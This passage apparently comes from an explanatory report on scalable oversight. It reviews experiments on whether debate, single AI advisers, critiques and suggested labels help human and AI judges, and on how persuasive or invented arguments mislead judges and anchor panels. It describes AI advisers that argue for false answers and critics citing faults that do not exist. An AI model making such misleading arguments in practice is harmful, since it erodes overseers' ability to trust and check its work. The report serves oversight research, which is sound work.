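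Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison as part of a study of 507 people, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose scientific topics that few people know well, such as quantum computers and the synthesis of mirror-image molecules. About half the participants began with a false belief about their topic, for example that nobody had yet built a working quantum computer. Each participant then chose between two more specific statements, read a debate or questioned a single adviser, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played all the advisers.

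| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58% | 68% |
| Single adviser (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57% | 73% |

The single adviser raised judges' confidence more than debate did but did not improve their accuracy. The gap between how sure judges were and how often they were right grew from 6 points to 25. Debate also raised confidence, but it raised accuracy more, so the gap shrank from 17 points to 10.

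The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may be recovery from an unlucky start. The groups' final accuracies differ by only nine points, which could be chance with so few people. How judges changed their minds is stronger evidence. After a debate, 35% of the judges who had been wrong switched to the right answer, and only 11% of those who had been right switched away from it. With a single adviser, 41% switched to the right answer and 44% switched away from it, so judges abandoned right and wrong answers at about the same rate.

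Verdicts were also more likely to be right when the judge was confident after a debate. Among people who had read debates, including some who later discussed them, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of verdicts where the judge was at least 75% sure. A developer could use the confident verdicts and send the others to more judges.

Discussion among the judges did little for accuracy. Carro and colleagues had 127 people read debates and then talk in small groups for up to ten minutes. Accuracy was 63.0% before these conversations and 62.2% afterwards, while average confidence rose from 56% before the debates to 71% after the conversations. This is close to what Heath and Gonzalez would have predicted. The researchers also put judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes from before any discussion. The majority was right 62.5% of the time, or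 65.3% when more confident judges' votes had more weight.

### Judges who already know what the AI thinks

In practice a judge usually sees the answer she is checking, and she probably expects a good AI system to be right. Seeing the answer and expecting it to be right can each cause confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes.

Suppose an AI system concludes that a contract is enforceable and makes six claims about it. Five are true, but the conclusion depends on the sixth, which is false. A judge who checks the first three claims and finds them correct will probably trust the conclusion more, although they have little bearing on it. Each true but irrelevant detail in an answer gives her another chance to be reassured.

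Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this with questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, and told them the AI's answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time" (75% were correct). The freelancers read each answer, searched the web for about 20 minutes, and gave a final probability that the answer was correct. Half of them also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up.

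The freelancers were more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. So was a later group who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Those who received suggestions were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, close to the AI's own 75%. Ten other people who searched the web without seeing the AI's answer also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers in the main experiment, and two scored lower than nearly all of them. Ten people are too few to show that working alone is better, but the AI's answers don't seem to have made the research more accurate.

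In an earlier experiment, Recchia and colleagues tried a common remedy, making people consider the opposite answer. They had 192 people each answer four questions with help from an older OpenAI model that was right on three of them. Half first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. This group was more accurate when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall, and its Brier scores were worse. The other group trusted the model more, which improves Brier scores when the model is right 75% of the time. A method that protects judges against bad advice can therefore look worse in a test where most of the advice is good.

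The same researchers re-examined data from Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, in which people with an AI assistant had outperformed both the assistant alone and people working without it. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Some of the original success may have come from participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the assistant said. That approach works as long as people know things the assistant doesn't, but it doesn't help them catch the assistant's mistakes.

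### When the judge is another AI system

Developers need far more verdicts than people can supply, so they would like AI judges to benefit from debate too. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, the results depended on which model was judging. When the models judged without any instructions about what to believe, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be due to chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these judges already knew many of the answers, so they had less to learn from a debate than people did.

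AI judges on a panel also sometimes gave up a right answer after discussing the debate with each other. The researchers told some judges to start from a false belief about the topic and others from a true one. When all three judges were copies of one model, a judge who alone held the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. Panels of different models showed the reverse pattern, but their judges also had different assigned personalities, which may have helped.

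Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined when a critic helps an AI judge. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a second copy of it said whether it agreed with the solution and why, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the weaker model also judged solutions when given only a defense from the model that wrote them. Unlike the single advisers described above, that model had chosen the answer it defended.

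Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Judges in these pairs approved fewer wrong solutions, which matters for training because each mistaken approval rewards a model for bad work.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. With a critic present, these judges did some checking of their own in at least 91% of their correct verdicts. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the arguments. These judges did their own checking in 61% to 82% of correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 53% with one. Each pair had either both a better critic and a judge that checked, or neither, so the five pairs can't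 show whether one would be enough alone.

A single critique provided nearly all the benefit. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as those who read the full debate at least 94% of the time. That makes critique much more efficient than debate when the aim is only to label an answer, though Elasky and colleagues didn't test whether longer debates are better for training the advisers.

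### Looking for the crux

Debaters have a reason to hide the weak points in their arguments. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead asked AI advisers to look for the crux of their dispute, the premise or step on which it depends. Two advisers who disagree about whether a contract is binding might find that the answer depends on whether a letter counted as acceptance. In each round, an adviser identifies the crux, reconsiders it, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The judge reads the exchange and decides.

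The researchers used 620 expert-level science and general-knowledge questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. Their main judges were two much weaker models.

| Help given to the judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Standard debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate explanations | 57.0% |
| Search for the crux | 62.1% |
| (Stronger adviser's answer, with no judge) | 64.6% |

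In each debate, one of the two advisers was right, so a judge who chose between them at random would score 50%. On average, then, the content of the debates did not help these judges. They did better when each adviser explained its answer without replying to the other.

The search for the crux did best of the four, but the judge contributed little. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and when the researchers checked one of the judges, it had accepted the agreed answer in all but two of 607 cases. The 62.1% therefore mainly measures how often the advisers settled on the right answer between themselves. When they agreed on a wrong answer, the judge almost never objected. Taking the stronger adviser's first answer would have been slightly more accurate, although a developer might not know in advance which adviser was stronger.

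The advantage of searching for the crux over debate also came mostly from one pair of advisers, averaging 21 points with that pair and 4 with the other. When Jiang and colleagues tried stronger judges, debate did slightly better. Judges who can follow the arguments seem to learn something from a continuing disagreement that they miss when the advisers settle it first.

### Reaching the right verdict for the wrong reason

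All these experiments count a verdict as correct if it matches the answer key. Suppose a program fails on negative numbers, but an AI critic tells the judge that it fails on empty files, which the program handles correctly. If the judge rejects the program, the verdict counts as correct and the critic gets credit for a fault that doesn't exist. A developer who acted on the critique would repair the wrong part of the program.

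*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell if a solution was flawed and, separately, whether they could identify the flaw. The solutions were to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, and experts marked or wrote the errors. Some models that were about equally good at judging whether solutions were flawed differed clearly in how well they identified the flaws.

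The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right conclusion about a computer program through faulty reasoning. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found the fault in 40% of these arguments, and human experts found it in 26%. Models have improved since o3's release in 2025, but people still have this difficulty, because a judge who sees that the conclusion is correct has little reason to keep looking for faults.

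Some of the experts' apparent failures may be differences of opinion. An AI model decided whether each description of a flaw matched the reference description, but two programmers can reasonably describe the same mistake differently or disagree about which of several mistakes matters most. So even in programming, experts can find it harder to agree on the reasons for a verdict than on the verdict itself.

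### Why opposing advisers differ from one

Suppose an adviser can make a convincing case for a true answer 90% of the time and for a false one 80% of the time. If a coin toss decides which of two answers the adviser defends, the judge will hear a convincing case 85% of the time, but only 53% of those convincing cases will be for the true answer. A judge who treats a convincing case as strong evidence will be far too confident. If two such advisers each defend a different answer, she will hear two convincing cases 72% of the time, which gives her an obvious reason to stay unsure.

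A second adviser doesn't automatically make her more accurate. A judge who made the best use of the arguments would be right 55% of the time with either one adviser or two. Accuracy improves if the second adviser exposes what is wrong with the false case. If the second adviser's replies reduced the false answer's success rate from 80% to 50%, and the true answer's stayed at 90%, she would be right 70% of the time.

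The experiments with people fit this explanation fairly well. In the Google DeepMind study and the experiment where participants read arguments for both answers, the opposing arguments didn't respond to each other, and overall accuracy didn't reliably improve. In the debates about COVID-19 and unfamiliar science, the advisers answered each other and accuracy rose. The studies differ in many other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. The judge must also be able to follow the reply, which may be why the weak AI judges did no better than chance.

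Quoted evidence, like a good reply, gives the judge something specific to check. It helped inexperienced fact-checkers, who were presumably missing some of it, but stopped helping once they had practised. One-sided explanations and displayed verdicts improve accuracy only to the extent that the AI is right more often than the judge would be alone. When it isn't, they can raise her confidence or lead her to repeat the AI's mistakes, and she may not notice.

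Judges could in principle learn from experience which advisers to believe. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss a series of reasoning questions with an AI adviser that had argued either only for right answers or only for wrong ones. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went on to follow the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded participants 48% of the time, and the one that had always been right 38%. Five conversations weren't enough for them to tell from the quality of the arguments whether an adviser was reliable. An editor who discusses short stories with an AI adviser also lacks that feedback, because the editor never learns the correct score.

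## What critiques do when there is no right answer to check against

Suppose the four editors read an AI critique saying that the story's narrator is lying, and their scores change from 3, 5, 8 and 8 to 7, 7, 8 and 8. Two of the editors may have missed the lie and now see a better story. Or the critique may have acted as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little, and pulled the low scores towards the opinion it seemed to express. In either case the editors now agree more closely, and the developer has no correct score to check theirs against.

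### People who reviewed an AI's labels

The closest direct experiment used suggested labels, not critiques. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) hired 410 people online, who made more than 7,000 annotations of quotes from recorded community conversations. In the main dataset, New Yorkers talked about the pandemic and their vaccine decisions. Annotators read 200 of these quotes and chose from 20 labels, such as "getting back to normal" and "mistrust or skepticism". Several labels could be defensible for one quote, and agreement in a trial run was low to medium. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

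Some annotators worked alone, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or as highlighted options on the form.

| | Working alone | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people applied | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people applied | 8% | 28% to 38% |
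| Match between GPT-4's labels and people's (F1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |

F1 is 1 when two sets of labels match perfectly and 0 when they have nothing in common. The 0.79 comes from the group that saw plain text.

The suggestions didn't save time, though annotators who saw them also had to rate their helpfulness, which may account for the extra seconds. The suggestions changed the labels a great deal, but the jump from 40% to over 80% somewhat exaggerates how far each person moved, because a majority vote magnifies small shifts. If all suggestions were equally easy to accept, raising one person's chance of applying a label from 45% to 70% would raise the majority's chance from 41% to 84%.

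People who saw suggestions for the New York quotes reported understanding the task better and feeling more confident in their answers. The evidence from a second dataset, of conversations in Boston, is less clear because the paper reports, in the same sentence, a significant rise in confidence and no rise in confidence in the task itself.

About 12% of answers to test questions were wrong, and suggestions made no significant difference to the error rate. This is only mildly reassuring, because the researchers had picked test questions on which nearly everyone already agreed. Those questions couldn't reveal whether suggestions misled people about contested quotes.

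GPT-4's measured performance rose from 0.47 to 0.79 although its labels had not changed. The open model Llama 3.1 70B rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the group that saw its suggestions. A developer who treats reviewed labels as an answer key is therefore scoring the model partly against its own answers. Seeing a model's suggestions can also affect what people conclude from the data. Annotators working alone found four quotes in which someone based a health decision on data, while those who saw GPT-4's plain-text suggestions found 19.

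Some of those 15 extra labels may be correct, because people overlook things when there are 20 options on the screen, and a suggestion could remind them. The two AI models allow a partial check on this. Their labels matched at only 0.62, so if each group of annotators had simply copied its own model, the groups' labels would have clearly differed.

But the two scores of 0.79 don't prove that this happened. Suppose each model applies 100 labels, and 62 of them are the same. A group of people who applied those 62, plus 19 of each model's other labels, would match both models at 0.81. So both groups could have chosen much the same labels. Comparing the groups directly would help settle this, and Schroeder and colleagues have released their annotations.

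It is also unclear how far the result applies to critiques. Unlike a suggested label, a critique gives reasons that an editor can check against the story, which might make it less misleading or more persuasive. The annotators were crowdworkers, and Schroeder and colleagues note that experts might resist suggestions more.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with an answer key. They had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People who were sceptical of AI caught more of the errors, and participants let more wrong figures through when correcting them took extra work. Beck and colleagues also warn that when annotators have all seen the same suggestion, their agreement can overstate the quality of their work.

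### Grant panels

Research funders have long faced a similar problem with panel discussion, which also gives every member the same information. When the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) considers a grant application, about three scientists usually review it in detail and announce their scores to the panel. Everyone then gives a score, and the average becomes the application's final score. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2019) report in *Laughter and the Chair* that panellists anchor their scores to the ones they have just heard.

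A slide presentation on this research, *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), reports agreement, measured by alpha, of 0.08 among individual reviewers, 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between panels. An observer at a single meeting would have seen scientists reach a reasonable consensus, but another panel could have reached an equally firm consensus on a different score for the same proposal.

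The figures are better evidence that discussion failed to increase agreement between the panels than that it reduced it. If reviewers agree at only 0.08, the average scores of two separate groups of three should correlate at about 0.22 even without discussion. A fall from 0.22 to −0.05 could easily be due to chance unless the panels scored a large number of applications.

The researchers think much of the convergence came from "score calibration talk", in which panellists discuss the scores themselves. Time spent on it correlated at 0.94 with how far reviewers' scores converged. This talk can help panellists use the scale in the same way, which is useful, but they may learn nothing new about the proposal from it.

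Studies of other funders' panels show something similar. In 2012, Mikael Fogelholm and colleagues reported that panel discussion did not make reviews of medical research proposals more reliable. Agreement between single reviewers in that study was about 0.23, according to *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* summarises earlier research as showing that discussion reduces disagreement among panel members without improving the reliability of the final score. In that paper's own European data, reviewers agreed closely even before they met, so there was little disagreement for discussion to remove.

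Panel discussion may also change scores more than it changes which proposals get funded. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line. The share is probably much larger among proposals that started near the line.

### The same songs in eight separate worlds

Comparing panels requires several of them to judge the same things without any contact. In the largest experiment of this kind, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 pop songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the rest among eight "worlds", each starting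 with no downloads, and also showed them how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

In all eight worlds, the popular songs took a larger share of downloads than they did among people who chose independently. A song's share also varied more from one world to another than between random halves of the independent group. The songs that independent listeners liked most rarely did badly and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but the rest could do either.

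The effects were stronger when the site listed songs in order of popularity, though some of that increase may have come from people trying whatever was at the top of the page. A visitor to any one world would still have seen listeners largely agreeing about which songs were good, and could not have known that another world favoured different ones.

A download count is a much cruder influence than a critique because it includes no reasons. Reasons might help people notice what is in a song, which would make different worlds more alike. But if each world had its own critic with its own enthusiasms, the worlds could move even further apart.

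### AI critiques of research papers

Scientific reviewing provides some early evidence about critiques. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, took a paper that a machine-learning conference had rejected in 2025 after its four reviewers scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8. ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a detailed critique without a score, and four new people read the critique and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. On that conference's scale, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it.

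Wang and colleagues suggest that the critique's long list of strengths and weaknesses may have anchored all four new raters near the borderline. This is plausible, but it rests on very little evidence. Two of the original four scores were already 5 or 6, and if each new rater had an even chance of giving one of those scores, all four would do so one time in 16. The new raters also did a different job from the original reviewers. Two of them never opened the paper, and people who have read only a summary of both sides have good reason to avoid extreme scores.

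However, the critique didn't determine a particular rating. When the researchers gave it back to ChatGPT and asked for a rating, it answered 8. If the critique did anchor people, it pulled them towards the middle rather than towards ChatGPT's rating. Similarly, an editor who reads six merits and six faults of a story may settle on a 6, even if one of the merits should outweigh everything else.

A critic can also shift a score by choosing what to mention. In *Peer review*, Gallo and Schmaling (2022) wrote mock reviewers' comments on research proposals, varied the risks and weaknesses mentioned, and had scientists score the proposals from the comments. The risks predicted the scores more strongly than the strengths did. So a critic can lower a score by mentioning more of the risks, even if every statement is true.

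A far larger trial suggests that AI critiques change few evaluations. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how AAAI-26, a major AI conference, gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review, without a score, alongside at least two human reviews. In 13.8% of survey responses, reviewers and senior committee members agreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and in 55.6% they disagreed. Yet in 46.6% they agreed that it had found concerns a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching.

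In at least 32% of the responses, people credited the AI with a difficult catch but did not report changing their minds. The catches may have been minor, since respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely than human ones to dwell on small issues. Some reviewers may have settled on a view before seeing the AI review.

More people may also have changed their minds than realised it. Anchoring is hard to notice in oneself, and the survey asked people to judge their own reactions without comparing their scores before and after. The 1,434 responses about AI reviews were voluntary and came from a committee of over 28,000, so the people who answered may not be typical. The 13.8% is therefore weak evidence of how much the reviews influenced decisions, and it doesn't show whether those who changed their minds were right to.

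### The case for critiques as criticism

Convergence isn't always bad. Good critics of art and literature often change people's minds by directing their attention. For example, a critic might point out that a story's narrator says on page 2 that she never learned to drive, but on page 9 remembers driving her sister to hospital. An editor who had thought this was a careless mistake and given the story a 3 can turn back, see that the narrator is lying, and find that the dull scene on page 5 now makes sense.

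When a critique helps an editor read a story better, her second score is better informed than her first, and she hasn't deferred to anyone by changing it. If all four editors agree after reading the critique, part of their earlier disagreement came from missing something. A developer who kept only the scores from before the critique, because they were independent, would be training on worse readings.

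Hume's wine tasters support this view. Once one taster mentions leather, other drinkers know to look for it, and some may taste it. Kant's objection still applies, because no critic can argue a reader into enjoying a story. But a critic can make sure the reader has noticed what there is to enjoy, and an AI critic can do this for every story a developer produces.

The argument depends on the critic pointing to something that is actually there. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *AesCanvas* that AI models' fluent critiques of images sometimes rested on invented evidence or missed the point. In one example, a model approved a mourning dress for a festive evening because of its silhouette and material. On 301 questions about whether an image suited a particular use, every model specialised in aesthetics scored below 30%, while Claude Opus 5, a general model, scored 92%. The specialised models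 would have scored higher by answering "no" to every yes-or-no question, since these made up most of the set and "no" was correct for 62% of them.

The way developers train a critic can also push its readers towards the average opinion. In *MuseCritic*, Zhuang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to write a critique of a song before scoring it. To create the first training examples, they showed another AI model the experts' average scores and had it write comments to match. On 200 test songs, the critic's scores correlated with the experts' averages at 0.91, compared with 0.88 for a model that scored songs directly. On 733 pairs of songs from another source, the critic chose the song listeners preferred in only about four more cases than an existing scoring model.

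*MuseCritic* aims to improve a model's scores, and its experiments don't test whether the critiques change listeners' opinions. If a developer showed the critiques to a panel, the panelists' opinions would presumably move towards the average opinion of the original experts. An editor with an unusual but well-founded taste would then read a persuasive case against her taste on every item. If what she values in a story is hard to put into words, even an accurate critique could distract her, much as giving reasons seemed to distract the jam tasters.

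### Tests that separate insight from conformity

Several experiments could show whether judges have noticed something or just gone along with a critic, and none of them requires an agreed score for the story.

| Test | If judges noticed something real | If judges followed an anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a fault that isn't in the story | Scores hardly move | Scores fall as much as for a real fault |
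| Give separate panels favourable and hostile critics | The panels stay fairly close | Each panel follows its critic |
| Give separate panels different neutral critics | The panels agree more than they would unaided | The panels agree less than they would unaided |
| Record scores before and after | Mainly the judges who had missed the feature move | Most judges move towards the critic's view |
| Ask again weeks later without the critique | The change lasts | Scores drift back |

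A developer could plant a contradiction in some copies of a story and have a critic point it out to every editor, including those whose copies don't contain it. If scores fell by 2 points for copies with the contradiction and by 1.5 for the others, only half a point of the fall would depend on what was in the story. The same method works for merits. A critic could praise a recurring image to every editor when only some of their copies contain it.

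Biswas and colleagues planted 783 faults in published papers to test an AI reviewer, not the people reading its critiques. The reviewer found 64% of the faults overall. It found 76% of errors in correctness but only 45% of problems with a paper's significance, which is probably the closest of their categories to a matter of taste. Gallo and Schmaling varied the critiques, but their reviewers had no proposals to check them against. A developer needs a test that combines the two designs.

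*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up to the eight-worlds experiment, reversed the songs' popularity rankings and showed the false figures to some of its 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the reversal did not take hold across the whole market. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* suggests how a better option can recover. If enough people choose what they think is best despite the crowd, their choices give others a reason to do the same. This could happen on a panel of editors only if they saw one another's scores.

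If one panel of editors read a favourable critique of a story and gave it an average score of 7, and another read a hostile critique and gave it a 4, the critiques would clearly have influenced the scores. But that wouldn't prove the editors were merely conforming, because the story might have a superb voice and a broken ending, and each critique might have pointed out only one of these. A third panel should therefore read both critiques. If its editors agreed more closely than an unaided panel, and other editors who read a different pair of opposing critiques reached similar scores, the critiques probably helped them see the story more fully. Researchers have run this kind of comparison mainly on questions with known answers, where advisers who replied to each other tended to help people more than a single adviser did.

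**Different critics for separate panels.** The formulas for combining judges show why this comparison matters. Suppose each panel has six judges, with the variance shares used earlier for wine: 0.34 for shared quality, 0.16 for private taste and 0.50 for noise. Suppose also that a critique adds another 0.34 shared by everyone who reads it. This addition could reflect a real merit that any good critic would mention, or one critic's slant.

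| Correlation | No critique | Critique reveals a real merit | Critique adds a slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges on the same panel | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Averages of two panels with the same critic | – | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Averages of two panels with different critics | – | 0.86 | 0.43 |

Without critiques, the averages of two panels would correlate at 0.76. To find out which explanation is right, a developer needs a second panel that reads critiques from a different critic. Higher agreement within one panel, or between two panels that read the same critique, isn't enough. The grant panels and the eight music worlds followed this design without AI critics, and in both cases people agreed much more within groups than between them.

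The test can fail when two good critics reveal different merits, because these would look like two slants. It can also fail when two AI critics share a slant, because that would look like a real merit. GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other better than either model's matched those of unaided people, although noise in the people's labels could explain some of that. At least one critic should probably be human.

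Comparing editors' scores before and after they read a critique is misleading without a comparison group, because scores change on a second reading anyway. Suppose an editor's scores average 6, her repeatability is 0.50, and she gives a story 3. If she rereads it without a critique, her second score will average 4.5. So if a developer picks the stories that editors disagreed about most and shows them a critique, their scores will tend to converge even if the critique is useless. For comparison, some editors should reread the story without a critique. Recording the first score can also bias the second, since people may defend a number they have already committed to.

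A developer could retest an editor weeks after she reads a critique to see whether it helped her understand the story or only anchored her judgment. If she understood that the narrator is lying, she should still know it a month later, while an anchor should matter less once the critique is out of sight. A persuasive falsehood can also stick, so the developer could ask her to find the passages that show the lie, and could give her a new story with an unreliable narrator and no critique. If she notices that the new narrator is unreliable, the critic has taught her something. The experiments with suggested labels and AI peer reviews measured only people's immediate reactions.

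As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published any of these tests with people judging fiction, design or music after reading AI critiques. A useful trial needn't be very large. If editors' scores typically vary by 2 points either side of the average, and half of the variance is noise, then noise alone will typically make an editor's two scores differ by about 2 points. A developer would then need about 64 pairs of before-and-after scores for true critiques, and 64 for fabricated ones, to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference in their effects. Detecting a half-point difference would take about 256 pairs of each, and more if a few editors supplied most of the scores. Finding enough judges should be possible, since 605 experienced reviewers scored proposals based on written assessments in *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* (Schmaling and Gallo, 2024).

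## What an overseer can still establish

Even a well-run test of critiques does not give the developer a correct score for the short story. She can still make narrower claims about the story, some much easier to defend than others.

### Faults that don't depend on taste

The overseer can be most confident about faults that don't depend on taste. A story may repeat a paragraph from a published one, put a patient's appendix on the left, or run to 3,000 words when the user asked for 1,000. She can check for these by searching a database of published fiction, asking a surgeon and counting the words. It helps to keep these checks separate from the scoring, because an editor who loves a story may give it an 8 despite a copied paragraph, and nobody could detect the copying from the score alone.

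A developer can estimate how many errors checkers miss by having two of them work independently. Suppose one finds 20 errors in a batch of stories, the other finds 15, and 12 errors are on both lists. The second checker caught 12 of the first one's 20, or 60%, so her 15 are probably about 60% of all the errors. That makes 25 in total, of which the two checkers have found 23. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to find. If the stories also contain ten anachronisms that neither checker knows enough history to spot, the estimate will still be 25.

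A check of this kind establishes that a sentence is false, but a false sentence isn't always a fault in a story. If the narrator is lying about being a surgeon, a false statement about where the appendix is in the body may be the story's best clue, and the editors again have to judge whether it works.

### Rejecting the worst and choosing the best

Wine judges were more consistent about wines they disliked, which suggests that a panel can reject poor work more safely than it can choose the best. A simple calculation also supports this. Suppose an editor reads 100 stories whose quality follows a bell curve, and she agrees with other editors only as closely as wine judges agree with each other (0.34). She will rank the story that best meets the editors' shared standard first about 14% of the time, and in her bottom half only about 4% of the time. If six editors average their scores, that story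 will rank first about 40% of the time and almost never in the bottom half.

Part of the difference is that discarding half the stories is a coarse decision. Naming the worst story would be as hard as naming the best. But a developer often needs only the coarse decision, and she can make it with a small panel as long as she doesn't then treat the order of the remaining stories as reliable.

Editors may all wrongly reject a story that breaks their shared standard on purpose, because they may dislike it at first. To check for this, a developer can send a random sample of rejected stories to readers with a different background, though those readers may have prejudices of their own. Rejection also becomes less useful as models improve, because they write fewer clearly bad stories.

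### Screening the judges

A developer can also make claims about her judges. In this invented example, four editors score the same four stories twice, some weeks apart.

| Editor | Story P | Story Q | Story R | Story S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 3, then 4 | 5, then 5 | 7, then 7 | 9, then 8 |
| Jonas | 6, then 6 | 6, then 6 | 6, then 6 | 6, then 6 |
| Kit | 8, then 8 | 3, then 4 | 5, then 5 | 2, then 2 |
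| Lena | 3, then 7 | 8, then 4 | 5, then 8 | 6, then 5 |
| Average of 20 other editors | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

If the developer looks only at how much scores change, Jonas is the best judge, although he may not have read anything. She therefore needs to compare how much an editor's scores vary between stories with how much they vary between readings of the same story. Iris and Kit pass this test, while Jonas and Lena fail it.

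Screening editors by their agreement with the other 20 would remove Kit as well, though he may be the only one who noticed that story S is a reworked fairy tale. The developer can ask him what he saw and check whether it is in the story. She can also change something that shouldn't matter, such as whether the title page credits a person or a machine, and see whether his score changes. If Kit passes these tests too, she has no reason to drop him based on the numbers.

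Screening takes more repeated readings than developers might expect. With ten repeated stories, an editor whose true repeatability is 0.50 could easily measure anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.86. With 50 stories, the range is still about 0.26 to 0.68. A developer who drops everyone who measures below 0.50 after ten stories will lose many good judges and keep some bad ones. Repeated readings also can't detect a stable prejudice, even in a large test.

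### Saying whose standard it is

The claim that one ending is better is hard to defend, but a poll can test whether about 70% of the magazine's subscribers prefer it. With 200 randomly chosen subscribers, the result would be accurate to within about six percentage points. The poll can't show that subscribers were the right people to ask, but a developer who names them at least makes that choice visible, and someone who cares more about novelists' opinions can poll them instead.

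She can also avoid choosing by offering several outputs. When 55% of editors ranked story X first and 45% ranked story Z first, Z won under the Borda count. Offering both stories would give every editor her first choice, and the developer wouldn't need to know how strongly anyone felt. This only works if the outputs really differ, and a model trained on pooled verdicts may produce two versions of the same story. Somebody at a magazine with room for only one story would also still have to choose.

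The least supported claim is that one competent story is better than another regardless of who reads them. Two recent methods for judging answers without an answer key might seem able to establish this.

### Scoring sources by how well they predict each other

Economists developed peer prediction to get honest answers from people when nobody can check those answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted it to AI models. The method relies on the idea that someone who understands a problem can often guess what mistake others will make, while those others can't guess her answer.

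In a slide presentation, Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, because following the curve adds a turn, but the obvious answer is 3. Suppose Alice answers 4 and predicts that Bob will say 3, while Bob answers 3 and predicts that Alice will say the same. Only Alice's prediction is right, so the simplest version of peer prediction ranks her as the better source, and the person running it doesn't need to know any geometry.

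If Alice also answers 3 and both predict 3, the method can't separate them, and the result gives no sign that they are wrong. Someone with an unusual error can rank even higher than someone with a shared one. If Dan mistakenly believes the answer is 5 but knows that most people say 3, he would outrank Bob exactly as Alice did.

The version for AI models doesn't ask sources for predictions. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one source's answer is, first without and then with a second source's answer to refer to. The second source earns:

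score = log(probability afterwards) − log(probability before)

This could go wrong with fiction. Suppose that half of all stories have a polished opening, and that Ada and Ben each pass 90% of those stories and 10% of the rest. The expert at first gives Ben a 50% chance of passing a story, then raises it to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) after learning that Ada passed the story. Using natural logarithms, Ada earns 0.49 when Ben agrees with her and loses 1.02 when he doesn't, for an average of 0.22.

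Cora ignores the openings and passes stories whose plots hold together, a quality neither of the other editors notices. If good plots are no more common in polished stories than in others, her verdicts don't help predict Ben's, so she earns 0. She could earn 0.22 by judging openings instead, which gives her a reason to stop judging plots. The scoring rewards the other editors' shared preference for polish as if it were good judgment.

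Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers are an equilibrium when everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related. Nobody gains by lying if the others are honest, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. When beliefs differ, the guarantee still holds approximately for a large enough group drawn from one population. It doesn't cover Cora, because in the proof each source has one private answer to report or disguise, and she has separate opinions about the plot and the opening. Ada and Ben are already honest about what they like.

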